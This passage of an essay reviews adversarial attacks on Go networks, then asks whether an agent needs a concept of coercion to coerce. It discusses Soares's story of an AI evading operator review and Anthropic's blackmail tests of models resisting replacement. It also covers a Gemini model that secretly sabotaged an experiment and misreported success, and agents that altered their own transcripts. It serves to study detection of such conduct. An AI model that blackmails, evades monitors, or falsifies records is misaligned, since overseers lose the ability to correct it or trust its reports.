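| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

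The researchers developed or adapted an attack for each network, so the differences between rows partly reflect how much effort went into each attack. The 72% comes from only 50 games. Overall, though, the networks clearly learned to beat the attacks they trained against but still lost to a new version of the same attack, which usually took much less computation than the networks' own training.

Ju and colleagues' mixed network looks more promising, but it was tested against an adversary that Wang and colleagues had trained against KataGo, and nobody adapted that adversary to the new network. In games started from 24 positions where a circular group was already forming, the adversary won 70.44% against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one. Tseng and colleagues' results suggest that an adapted attack would do considerably better. KataGo has also continued to train since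 May 2024, so the table doesn't show how vulnerable its current networks are.

### A missing concept or a flawed one?

David Wu, KataGo's creator, offered an explanation in the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. In a convolutional network, each point can pass information only to its neighbours, so the network may count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. This works if the group branches like a tree, but if it forms a ring, the total can go around again and include the same liberties twice. For a ring with six liberties, the network would count 12 after the second lap.

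Wu thought it more than 70% likely that this is broadly what happens. In support, Wu found that KataGo's misjudgement goes away if one edits the position to break the ring, even when the small group inside remains surrounded. Such rings matter in perhaps fewer than one in a thousand ordinary games, so training did little to push the network towards a more complicated method.

In a later comment on Du's post, Wu suggested that the network may be overcounting eyes rather than liberties. Counting part of an eye several times would explain why the network predicts so confidently that the ring is safe, because a group with two eyes lives whatever surrounds it, while one with many liberties can still die.

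Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the error by comparing KataGo's activations on a ring and on a nearly identical position where changing one stone breaks the ring. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly in layer 26. Training on circular positions changed these channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did. This links the channels to the error but doesn't show that they cause it. One could test whether they do with Du's method, by copying these channels' activations from the broken ring to the intact one and checking whether KataGo's evaluation then reflects the danger.

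This evidence suggests a flawed concept of a living group more than a missing one. KataGo judges ordinary groups extremely well, and its error depends on a specific feature of the position. This view is compatible with Tseng and colleagues' claim that Go programs fail to represent cyclic shapes. A network that can't tell whether a chain of stones forms a ring may have a concept of life that fails only for rings.

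The more sceptical view is that KataGo has no general concept of life, only many rules of thumb that usually give the same result. The nine-round defence experiment provides some evidence for this, because the adversaries kept winning by changing the size of the ring or the shape of the group inside it, and these changes make little difference to a human defender. Wu notes in a comment on *Beyond the board* that circular fights vary in a huge number of ways, and that the network seems to apply too little of what it learned from ordinary fights to them.

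Weaker evidence comes from Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, which broke KataGo's evaluations down into the contributions of different combinations of stones. Most of the important combinations contained many stones, and such combinations tend to be specific to one position. But the researchers examined only ten stones at a time and attribute the complexity of these combinations partly to a bias in the positions KataGo trained on.

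The transformer's failure also complicates Wu's explanation. A transformer doesn't have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour, yet it lost to the same kind of attack, so convolution can't be the whole cause. The transformer could still have learned a counting method that fails on rings. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays itself may never explore the positions it misjudges.

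It was unclear whether Stockfish's threat bonus misrepresented a threat or correctly represented an attack, and KataGo's internal count could likewise be a correct count of something other than liberties. But KataGo's value network is meant to predict the winner, so a 99% chance of winning in a lost position is a mistake either way. It seems reasonable to call the concept flawed, as long as this doesn't imply that a single state represents life for every kind of group.

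### When search repairs the mistake

Search fixed nearly all of the forgotten chess puzzles because Leela's evaluation improved sharply after just one move. By contrast, KataGo's network may keep rating its ring as safe for many moves. Its evaluation stays favorable until a simulation gets close to the capture, so the search gets little signal to explore that line further. For the undefended network, going from 4,096 simulations to 10 million lowered the adversary's win rate only from 97.3% to 72%. With 10 million simulations, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

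Tseng and colleagues also discovered the gift attack, which is easier for search to fix. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones because it expects to capture one back. But recapturing would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations per move, but it does less well than the circular attacks when KataGo searches more. Wu points out in the same discussion that the mistake is only two or three moves deep.

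The gift attack is also a clear case of a network failing to use information in its input. KataGo's input marks moves that the repetition rule forbids, but Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same under different versions of the rule. The same shape is harmless in most games, so the network has probably learned to treat it as harmless everywhere.

More search also protects against some circular attacks. One attack, which Tseng and colleagues trained against the nine-round network, won 81% of games when the network used 512 simulations but only 4% when it used 4,096. The Hex agent could rely on search before its network encoded a concept, but KataGo's search has to reach positions that its network judges roughly correctly.

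### A language model's use of the word "atari"

KataGo outputs moves and evaluations, so researchers have to infer its concepts from its play or activations. A language model can also name Go concepts. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (Chen, Deng and Paullada, 2026) tested whether a model that uses the word "atari" can tell when it applies and what the move is worth.

LoGos is a language model with seven billion parameters that recommends Go moves and explains them. A version of it was further trained on 9,398 moves with human comments, each labelled with a Go term and KataGo's estimated chance of winning. Given a position and a possible move, this version writes a term, a win rate and a comment, in that order, without searching.

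The positions come from professional games and were selected with KataGo to meet strict conditions. The table gives KataGo's average estimated chance of winning after each move.

| Position | What move A does | After A | After B, a good move elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Gives atari, and the opponent must answer | 48.0% | 52.9% |
| Y | Doesn't give atari | 4.6% | 48.6% |
| Z | Gives atari, but the opponent does better elsewhere | 3.8% | 47.9% |

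The X and Y positions form 1,000 pairs. The two positions in a pair differ only in the location of one stone, which gives the threatened group an extra liberty in Y. The chess probes for mate threats lacked this kind of strict comparison. A separate set of 500 Z positions tests whether the model distinguishes atari from sente.

The model labelled A correctly in both positions for only 14.6% of the pairs. In 58.1%, it labelled A as atari in both. Overall, it labelled A as atari in 72.7% of the X positions and 59.6% of the Y positions, so removing the threat had only a small effect. If its labels in X and Y had been independent, it would have got about 29% of the pairs right. It did worse because it usually gave A the same label in both positions.

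The model wasn't labelling moves at random, though, since it correctly said that B wasn't an atari in both X and Y for 91.8% of the pairs. It has probably learned what an atari tends to look like, such as a move next to a group with few liberties, without reliably counting those liberties. Its accuracy on real ataris also fell from 69.8% for groups of two stones to 58.0% for groups of five or more, perhaps because a large group's liberties are harder to track.

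To measure preferences, Chen and colleagues compared the win rates that the model predicted for A and B. The predictions were mostly close to 0% or 100%, so the researchers counted a preference only when one move was above 50% and the other below. This left about 9% of the Y and Z positions. Of these, the model correctly preferred B in 19.5% of the Y positions and 46.7% of the Z positions. It did much better with obviously bad moves, ranking them below the good alternatives in at least 89.8% of the cases that counted.

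The model's label for A was closely related to its preference.

| Position | Preferred A after calling it atari | Preferred A after calling it something else |
|---|---|---|
| X | 96.0% | 40.9% |
| Y | 90.8% | 50.0% |
| Z | 73.1% | 26.3% |

In both Y and Z, the model favoured A far more often when it had labelled the move an atari, even though the threat doesn't exist in Y and isn't worth making in Z. The samples are small; the 73.1%, for example, is 19 of 26 positions.

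KataGo and LoGos fail in nearly opposite ways. KataGo usually evaluates threats to capture very well, but it misjudges whether groups with an unusual shape are safe. LoGos has a word for the threat, but it uses the word where there is no threat and tends to overvalue the moves it describes this way. A list of the threats LoGos names would therefore be a poor guide to the threats on the board, though it might help predict which moves the model favours.

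Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the label causes the preference. The model writes the term before the win rate, so the word "atari" could itself raise the predicted win rate. But a group that looks short of liberties could also lead the model both to write "atari" and to predict a higher win rate. Inserting a different term into the model's answer and letting it continue could distinguish these explanations. If the predicted win rate changed with the word while the board stayed the same, the label would be at least part of the cause. The researchers also tested only one model after one round of training, so other Go language models may connect the word to the board more reliably.

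## Whether a coercive plan must contain a concept of coercion

Suppose a company's purchasing agent has to get a manager to approve an invoice, and it can read the manager's old emails, some of which are embarrassing. Its search selects a message hinting that the emails might get out. Does some part of the agent have to represent that message as coercion?

In the small game modelled on Schelling's, Row's program committed itself to a punishment only because doing so gave a payoff of 2 instead of 1. But that game had very few outcomes, and the binding move was already listed as an option. An agent that deals with people has to find a coercive plan among a great many others, and one might expect that search to require more understanding of what the plan does.

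### Soares's argument

In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares writes, "Deceptiveness is not a simple property of thoughts." He argues that an AI deceives its operators because doing so would in fact help with its task, and because its developers have built something that is good at using helpful facts in general. He wrote the piece after conversations with researchers at large AI companies who seemed to think they could just train AI not to deceive.

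With coercion in place of deception, the argument goes like this:

1. In some situations, coercing a person would serve an agent's objective better than anything else it could do. This is a fact about the situation.
2. A general search finds and uses facts that serve its objective.
3. It can use this fact without classifying the resulting plan as coercive.
4. So a detector that looks for the classification can miss the plan.

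The conclusion is fairly modest, because it doesn't say how often the detector will fail.

Soares illustrates the original argument with an invented story. An AI designs biology experiments and sends the instructions to a lab run by people. Training against deception has given it an internal censor that shuts down any reasoning about how to deceive. The operators read unusually long instructions before the lab starts work and often discard them. The AI has no memory of the discarded ones. It can learn only that longer instructions take disproportionately longer to start, and from this it estimates a more than 1% chance that its next batch will block the lab for 200 years.

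The censor stops the AI from considering how to avoid the operators' review, but not from investigating delays, which is useful in all kinds of tasks. The AI finds that the delays depend on the length and novelty of the instructions and on the kinds of questions the operators asked that day. Then the censor interrupts it. A monitoring process responds by translating the situation into an abstract graph and searching that, a method that has worked on other problems. The graph represents each operator and how carefully they tend to check the AI's output. The search returns a plan to wait for a particular weekday and send about a dozen small requests first.

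This plan gets the instructions past the operators, and the censor doesn't react because it has never had to work on graphs. Extending the censor to graphs might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or solve network routing problems, for which it uses the same format.

Soares calls the story unlikely and overly specific, so it is an illustration rather than evidence. A later reviewer counted the post as a substantial influence but thought the idea could be developed with less reliance on stories.

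Something similar happened in a real system that did no reasoning. Around 2000, the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms that copy themselves and mutate, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, the program measured the mutant's speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to pause in the test environment and speed up again after release. When Ofria made the test environment harder to recognise, they evolved to speed up at random, so some of them passed. Nothing in these organisms represented Ofria or the purpose of the test, so there was no deceptive thought for a censor to block. Ofria finally solved the problem by monitoring the organisms in the main simulation and deleting any that became faster than their ancestors.

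### When coercion pays

Coercion doesn't always benefit the agent that uses it, and designers have some control over whether it does. It never does in chess, and Row's threat was useless without the binding move. The purchasing agent is in a similar position to Row, because it would gain nothing by leaking the emails after the manager has refused. A manager who knew this could ignore the hint.

However, the agent might be able to schedule a job that publishes the emails on Friday unless the invoice has gone through, and then notify the manager. Scheduling a job, changing folder permissions and sending a notification are all ordinary office tasks, but together they make the kind of commitment Schelling described. Soares mentions an extreme version for deception, in which an AI decides that a problem is too hard and writes another AI to solve it. If the first AI doesn't copy its censor into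 the second, the omission isn't itself a deceptive act. The purchasing agent may not need a commitment at all, since a manager who doesn't know how the agent works may fear the leak anyway.

Soares sees at least two ways to solve the problem. Developers could ensure that deception would not help with any of the AI's goals, so that the AI could consider deceiving its operators and correctly decide against it. Or they could ensure that the AI never discovers, by combining its ways of thinking, that deception is useful. Soares thinks people who want to train deception away are relying on the second option, and that this option requires a very thorough understanding of the AI. Developers would probably have to approve the subjects the AI may reason about, and have people review any new combination of methods that sharply raised its predicted chance of success.

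For coercion, the first option is sometimes easy. The company could deny the agent access to the emails or the ability to publish anything. But an agent that can do a wide range of useful work will usually have some way of harming people, so these restrictions won't always be enough. The company could also penalise coerced approvals in the agent's objective, but then it would need a way to recognise them.

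Several commenters on the post thought that an AI could have honesty as a goal and use its intelligence to check whether its plans were misleading, just as it would look for errors in an experiment. One of them imagined a business run by people with firm moral rules. Someone proposes treating the business as a path through a graph, searching for the best path, and committing in advance to hire contractors for whatever steps the search returns. The others would recognise this as a way around their rules and refuse, unless they could check that the path didn't require a contractor to break the rules.

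This is a good answer if training can produce such a goal. Sceptics in the same discussion argued that developers can punish only the deceptions they recognise, so training is more likely to produce a set of habits than a goal. They also argued that deception covers such a large and irregular range of behaviour that learning to avoid it is harder than learning to pursue a concrete goal. Another commenter pointed out that language models learned to write poetry, which nobody can define well either. The reply was that a slightly wrong idea of deception could do a lot of damage, unlike a slightly wrong idea of poetry.

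I don't think either side settled this, but the proposal gives the concept a different purpose. An agent may need a concept of coercion to reliably avoid coercing people, even if it can coerce them without one.

### What the search can find

How general a search is depends on which actions it considers, how far ahead it looks and how accurate its evaluations are. Even with very long searches, KataGo often failed to save its circular groups, and the agent that learned to extort needed training that took its opponent's later behaviour into account. A purchasing agent that evaluated only the next hour, or that badly underestimated how people respond to threats, might never choose the hint about the emails even if the hint would work.

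After reading a draft of the post, Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center asked why the easiest strategy left open by the censor would be a translation into a graph rather than something far more mundane. Soares agreed that this was a fair question and that the idea needed more work. The same question applies to coercion. The purchasing agent could also send a reminder, offer a discount or ask someone more senior, and its search will choose the hint only if the hint scores higher than all of these. Blocking one coercive plan will therefore lead to another only if coercion scores so high that the next-best plan is also coercive.

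### Whether the plan needs a label

For detection, the most important premise is that a search can find a coercive plan without a concept of coercion. This premise may be wrong, because training compresses repeated search results into reusable features. AlphaZero's network came to encode mate threats, and an agent trained on many successful threats might similarly form an internal state that means "this person will give in out of fear". A detector could then look for that state.

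This is plausible for plans that an agent uses often. But in Hex, search dealt with threats to bridges before the network clearly encoded bridges, so an agent's earliest coercive plans could also come before the feature. A plan that is rarely used might never produce the feature at all. The feature could also be narrow. Leela Zero appears to have separate channels for the four directions of a ladder, and an agent might likewise have one feature for leaked emails and another for bad references. Language models differ because they are trained on human writing about threats before they plan anything. But a model can have a word for something and still misapply it, as LoGos does with "atari".

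Another reason for doubt is that planning around a person requires a model of how that person will respond. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment if it performs well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals. An approximation of this model can be extracted from the agent's policy, with an error that shrinks as the agent gets better or can achieve more complex goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly hidden or random environments, which are closer to dealing with people. For goals that require planning to depth n, the original theorem gives an error proportional to 1/√n at most. The extension lowers this to (log n)/n and requires the agent to achieve fewer goals.

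An agent that reliably gets approvals from many different managers therefore probably has a model of them, but the model doesn't have to represent why they approve. To choose the hint, the agent needs only two predictions, such as a 0.8 chance of approval after the hint and a 0.5 chance after an offer. Representing fear is useful if it helps the agent predict responses in new situations, for example that the hint won't work on a manager who has already made the emails public. It becomes more useful as the people and messages become more varied.

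Even then, a representation of fear isn't a representation of coercion. Most agents that work with people will need to model those people. A tutoring program, for example, has to predict how a student will respond to a hard exercise, so a detector that flagged every plan containing a model of a person would flag nearly everything the program did.

The graph in Soares's story contains a model of the operators. Someone who inspected it could see that the plan depends on how carefully the operators check, even though the censor can't. Xu made a similar objection, that people who want non-deceptive AI mostly want to train it to report its internals faithfully, not just to penalise deception. If the AI reported that the operators were likely to check this batch less carefully, they wouldn't need the word "deception" to see the problem. Soares answered that some researchers at major labs seemed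 to regard penalties as a workable plan. He also expected honest reporting to run into a similar difficulty, because he thought an AI could understand its own reasoning and still not care about reporting it.

*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (2025) argues that anyone who wants to detect deception by inspecting a network must first work out how descriptions like "deception" relate to the algorithms inside it. A commenter on that post worried that insisting on a complete solution could get in the way of a useful partial one, because researchers can already detect some cases in which a model believes one thing and says another. The commenter granted that such detection might not work for every kind of deception, particularly the kind Soares describes. In *Charbel Raphael and Lucius discuss interpretability*, a 2023 debate, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie opened by claiming that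 auditing a network for deception in this way is out of reach.

The commenter's point seems right as far as it goes. A detector for lies that the model recognises as lies would be useful, but if it found none, that would be weak evidence that the model's plans don't mislead anyone. The same would be true of a detector for threats.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

One can also judge a plan by its effects on people. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists an AI system's foreseeable effects among the possible grounds for attributing an intention to it, and compares this approach with negligence, which in law depends on whether someone could have foreseen the harm.

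Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe manipulation using four properties, and none of them requires the system to have a label for what it is doing:

- **Incentive:** influencing the person increases the reward that the system receives in training.
- **Intent:** one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.
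- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- **Harm:** the influence leaves the person worse off than they would otherwise have been.

One can check for an incentive by drawing a causal diagram and looking for a path from the system's actions to its reward that goes through the person. A recommender system that maximises viewing time has such a path, because changing a viewer's tastes can make them easier to please later. But a system may never learn to act on an incentive. Acting on it may also require planning over a long period, since a recommender can't get someone addicted in a single step.

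Requiring intent helps exclude accidents. If a system trying actions at random happens to send one manipulative message, the other three properties could all be present. But researchers don't agree on how to measure intent. Carroll and colleagues describe a difficulty much like Soares's. If a system divides up the world differently from people, its planning may not look like planning to influence anyone's mind, even when it has that effect.

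In this account, covertness separates manipulation from coercion. Someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) points out that guilt trips are a classic form of manipulation and needn't be hidden, so the boundary is less clear than this. Still, coercion leaves the victim's reasoning intact and relies on the victim choosing the only acceptable option, so the victim has to understand the threat, whereas deception works only if the victim doesn't understand what is happening.

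This should make coercion easier to detect from the outside, because at least one person knows about it. But *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) notes that threats can be implicit. A remark about the emails might be clear to the manager but mean nothing to an auditor who hasn't read them.

Harm, like coercion in Nozick's definition, must be judged against a baseline. Comparing people with how they were before the influence doesn't work well, because people change anyway and many changes are good. A news service, for example, is supposed to change its readers' beliefs. One can instead estimate how people would have changed without the system, but Carroll and colleagues ask what "without" means. For a recommender, it could mean random recommendations, posts in chronological order, a competitor's product or no platform at all.

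### Intention in a causal model

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intent more exactly. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

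For an agent that follows the policy π, the main condition is

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with the outcomes Y fixed as they would be under π]

where U is the agent's utility, π̂ is some other policy it could have followed, and Y is a set of outcomes. The set has to be as small as possible, which keeps side effects like Alice's car out of it. It can contain several outcomes if the agent needs all of them as reasons. The definition also fixes the outcomes only in situations where the agent's choice makes a difference. If a viewer falls asleep with the app running, the recommender didn't intend that viewing time, because nothing it did affected it.

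Suppose the purchasing agent's utility is 1 if the manager approves the invoice and 0 otherwise. The hint succeeds with probability 0.8 and a plain request with probability 0.1. If the hint works through the manager's fear of a leak, then a plain request that left the manager just as afraid would also succeed with probability 0.8. The two would be equally good, so the agent intends the fear. Suppose the hint also gives the manager a headache. If the manager had the same headache after the plain request, that request would still succeed with probability 0.1, so the headache is only a side effect.

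Under this definition, the agent frightens the manager as a means of getting approval, and the calculation shows this without requiring the agent to have an internal state for fear or coercion. But the definition uses the agent's beliefs about causes and effects, which are hard to determine from a neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which an observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always acts optimally, whatever the observer changes, and switches from its alternative policy only when it does strictly better by switching.

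They apply this to agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far end of each level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of one such agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places changed its route, so it did intend to get the coin.

In one test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken naively, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive, because it stopped helping once the user already knew. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the added sentence named the explosive. Or it may have recognised this all along, and the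 sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the observer tried to change only whether the user already knew how to make the explosive, but changed something else as well.

### A counterfactual test for threats

Ward and colleagues' recommender example suggests a way to test for threats. A viewer likes either comedy or drama, and the recommender knows which. The viewer will watch anything they like and anything addictive, so recommending what they like and recommending addictive videos both succeed with probability 1. If the viewer is replaced with one whom addictive content doesn't tempt, recommending what they like still always succeeds, but recommending addictive videos never does. This shows that only the addictive policy depended on the temptation, even though both policies had the same value for the first viewer.

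For threats, one can similarly compare the actual recipient with one who isn't afraid of the agent:

D(m) = P(comply after m) − P(comply after m, without fear that the agent will cause the harm)

Suppose the purchasing agent is choosing between the hint and an honest offer of a discount. The table also includes a warning that someone outside the company is about to publish the emails, and that approving the invoice for security work would prevent it.

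| Message | Chance of approval | Without fear that the agent will cause a leak | Without fear of any leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint at a leak | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Honest offer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Warning about an outsider | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

For the hint, D is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so most of its chance of success depends on the manager's fear of the agent. For the offer, D is 0. The agent picks the hint over the offer because 0.8 is more than 0.5. Without the manager's fear, the agent would pick the offer, because 0.5 is more than 0.1.

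This test is especially convenient for a search-based agent that has a separate model of the people it deals with. One can edit the model so that the manager doesn't fear the agent, run the search again, and see whether the plan changes. Nobody has to find a state that represents coercion. It also doesn't matter whether the agent would carry out the threat, because a bluff gets the same score as a sincere threat if the manager is equally afraid.

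### Where the test fails

The test depends on an accurate model of the recipient. The agent may have learned accurately that hints work 80% of the time without ever meeting a manager who wasn't afraid, so its figure of 0.1 for an unafraid manager could be little more than a guess. If each probability could be wrong by 0.1, D could be wrong by 0.2. That wouldn't matter much for the hint, but it would for a message with a D of 0.15. If an agent has only a policy and no separate model of people, the tester has nothing to edit and would have to use a simulated recipient or run experiments.

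A recipient's stated reasons for complying may not show whether a threat affected the decision. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of AI agents that try to influence each other, 943 approvals followed a threat. The approval messages contained 71 sentences about the threats or their costs, but none gave the threats or costs as a reason to approve. The threats may have had no effect, or the recipients may not have reported it. To find out which, one has to compare approval rates with and without the threat.

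D also measures whether a threat works, so it can miss one that doesn't. Suppose the manager would probably have approved the invoice anyway, so that the hint succeeds with probability 0.8 and would succeed with probability 0.75 without the fear. D is then only 0.05, although the agent has still tried to frighten someone. An auditor would want to calculate D both from the manager's actual responses, to measure the threat's effect, and from the agent's own predictions, which would reveal the attempt if the agent wrongly expected the fear to make a big difference.

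The choice of baseline is a problem here too. "Without fear" could mean that the manager considers a leak by the agent impossible, or only that the manager is no more afraid than before the message. Suppose the agent leaked a colleague's emails last month, and an honest offer now succeeds with probability 0.7 instead of 0.5. The offer contains no threat, but its D is 0.2 compared with a manager who has no fear at all, and 0 compared with the same manager just before the message. However, under the second baseline, D would also be 0 for an agent that frightened everyone once and has made only polite requests since. Nozick's example of the slave owner raises the same problem.

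Researchers who run experiments on people also have to choose a baseline. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compared talking to an AI model with reading flip cards. On health topics, people who talked to a model that hadn't been explicitly instructed to manipulate were less likely to strengthen their beliefs than people who read the cards. We can't tell from this how either group would compare with people who received no information.

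Warnings are perhaps the hardest case. The warning about an outsider has a D of 0 because the test removes only the manager's fear that the agent will cause the leak. A cruder test that removed all fear of a leak would give it 0.7, the same as the hint, and would penalise an agent for telling the manager something true and useful. But the narrower test depends on what the manager believes. If the agent invented the outsider and planned to leak the emails itself, the manager wouldn't fear the agent and D would still be 0. Conversely, if an agent with no access to the emails gave a sincere warning and the manager took it as a threat, D would be high even though the agent couldn't have caused the leak.

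Separating these cases also requires knowing what the agent controls. An auditor could check whether the chance of a leak after a refusal depends on the agent's own actions. This check would not rule out warnings in Schelling's sense, such as an agent telling a manager that it will report a safety violation unless the manager fixes it. D could be high because the manager fears the report, so the auditor would also have to check whether the agent would file it anyway.

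Using D to select plans would create another problem. Suppose the agent drafts 1,000 messages, a filter rejects every message with an estimated D above 0.2, and the search picks the most effective message left. Some of the remaining messages will be threats whose effect the recipient model underestimates. These will tend to be among the most effective, so the search is likely to pick one. Ofria's organisms got past the test environment in the same way, and like them, the agent doesn't need a concept of the filter. An auditor could reduce the problem by using D only for occasional checks and keeping the results out of training, though some threats would then get through between checks.

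## Detecting coercion and manipulation in language-model agents

The purchasing agent's search was separate from its model of the manager, so an auditor could edit the model and run the search again. Language-model agents rarely have this separation. They may write out several plans and compare them before acting, which resembles a search, but their predictions about people are somewhere in their activations, along with everything else they compute.

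The methods from the board games carry over quite well to language models. Researchers can train probes on a model's activations, change the activations, and check whether the output changes. As with the board games, a probe may respond to something that merely accompanies the concept, and the model may not use the information the probe finds.

In some ways, language models should be easier to inspect than chess networks. They learn from human writing that explicitly names threats and blackmail, so they may learn to represent these concepts before they ever act as agents. They also often plan in words that people can read.

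But coercion has no ground truth like that of a mate threat. The rules of chess determine whether a player could give mate if the opponent passed, so McGrath and colleagues could label as many positions as they liked. To label a message as coercive, someone has to judge whether the sender controls the harm and what the recipient was entitled to. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because it rewards results. If a certain kind of remark gets invoices approved, training makes that kind of remark more likely, whether or not anyone has called it a threat.

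### The blackmail experiments

In 2025, Anthropic tested language models in fictional situations where harming someone would help them reach a goal or avoid shutdown. In the best-known one, the model acts as an email assistant named Alex at an invented company. It reads company emails showing that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the replacement.

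Fortune (2025) reported these rates of blackmail:

| Model | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

This fits Schelling's definition of a threat well. Revealing the affair after the replacement would do nothing to keep Alex running, so the information is valuable only while the executive can still give in. The rates measure how models respond to a situation that researchers built around an opportunity for blackmail, not how often an agent would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

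The cause of the blackmail matters for detection because, if reinforcement learning had taught the models that blackmail works, they might have had no particular concept of it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered this kind of explanation for Claude 4 but favoured another. In their view, Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of chats without tools, so it didn't teach the model how to behave as an agent. In the blackmail test, the model then treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in such a story might.

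Their experiments support this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. So the models in the 2025 results were probably reproducing a kind of coercion that their training text describes by name. This kind is easier to detect than the unlabelled plans Soares worries about, and a detector that catches it may still miss those plans.

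Kutasov and colleagues also trained Sonnet 4 on situations similar to the tests. Before this training, it misbehaved at an average rate of 22% across three tests. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, worked just as well.

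According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic's models stopped blackmailing in these tests from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards, though the company still treats the problem as open. One reason for caution is that training a model on material similar to a test can fix its behavior in that test without improving it much elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero through such training, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

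Sonnet 4.5 may also have recognised some of the tests. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* discusses a case study by Anthropic's researchers of the model's awareness that it was being evaluated. When they subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, its misalignment rate rose from 0% to 8%. The model's good behaviour therefore depended partly on a representation unrelated to blackmail.

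At least one attempt at coercion has also happened outside a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose proposed change to a software library was rejected by a volunteer maintainer. The agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to get the decision reversed. This is an unusual threat by the definition used for the purchasing agent, because the agent had already done the harm. The attack could pressure the maintainer only if he expected more attacks or hoped that the agent would withdraw the first one.

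### What the models write before they act

In the blackmail scenario, the model's written reasoning can make it plain to any reader that a threat is coming. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes an early version of Sonnet 4.5 whose reasoning included the line "only 7 minutes remain", a comparison of its options and the decision to blackmail the executive.

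Lynch and colleagues found similar candour in a newer model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working on a fictional research project, objected to an experiment that its team had decided to run. It reasoned that open resistance would fail and wrote, "The key, then, is to intervene subtly." It secretly made the experiment ineffective, reported success, and admitted this only when the project leader asked directly. Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11 of them. In 12 of the 20, it wrote that the situation might be a test, so these rates may not carry over to real work.

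In a fraud scenario, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide a suspicious payment from investors and never wrote that it was doing so. In another run of the same scenario, it recognised the problem and refused. In the first run, it may have missed the fraud, or it may have recognised the fraud and not written this down. Lynch and colleagues say these two failures need different safeguards, and they treat written reasoning with caution because it may not reflect how a model reached its decision.

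Agents may also tamper with the record of what they did. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's claim that its monitor for written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, had it been running. But the agents had studied how to alter their own transcripts, because they believed a scorer would read them. The evaluation organisation METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones. Henry points out that, as far as the reports show, nobody examined what the model was computing.

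Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model can work out in its activations how a manager will respond to a hint, that prediction may not appear in its written reasoning.

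### Turning activations into text

Because written reasoning may become harder to monitor, Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. One approach uses tools that translate activations into ordinary language.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how one such tool works. It consists of two language models. The first receives an activation vector h from the model under study and writes a short text about it. The second receives only the text and tries to reconstruct the vector. Training reduces the average error

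L = mean of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

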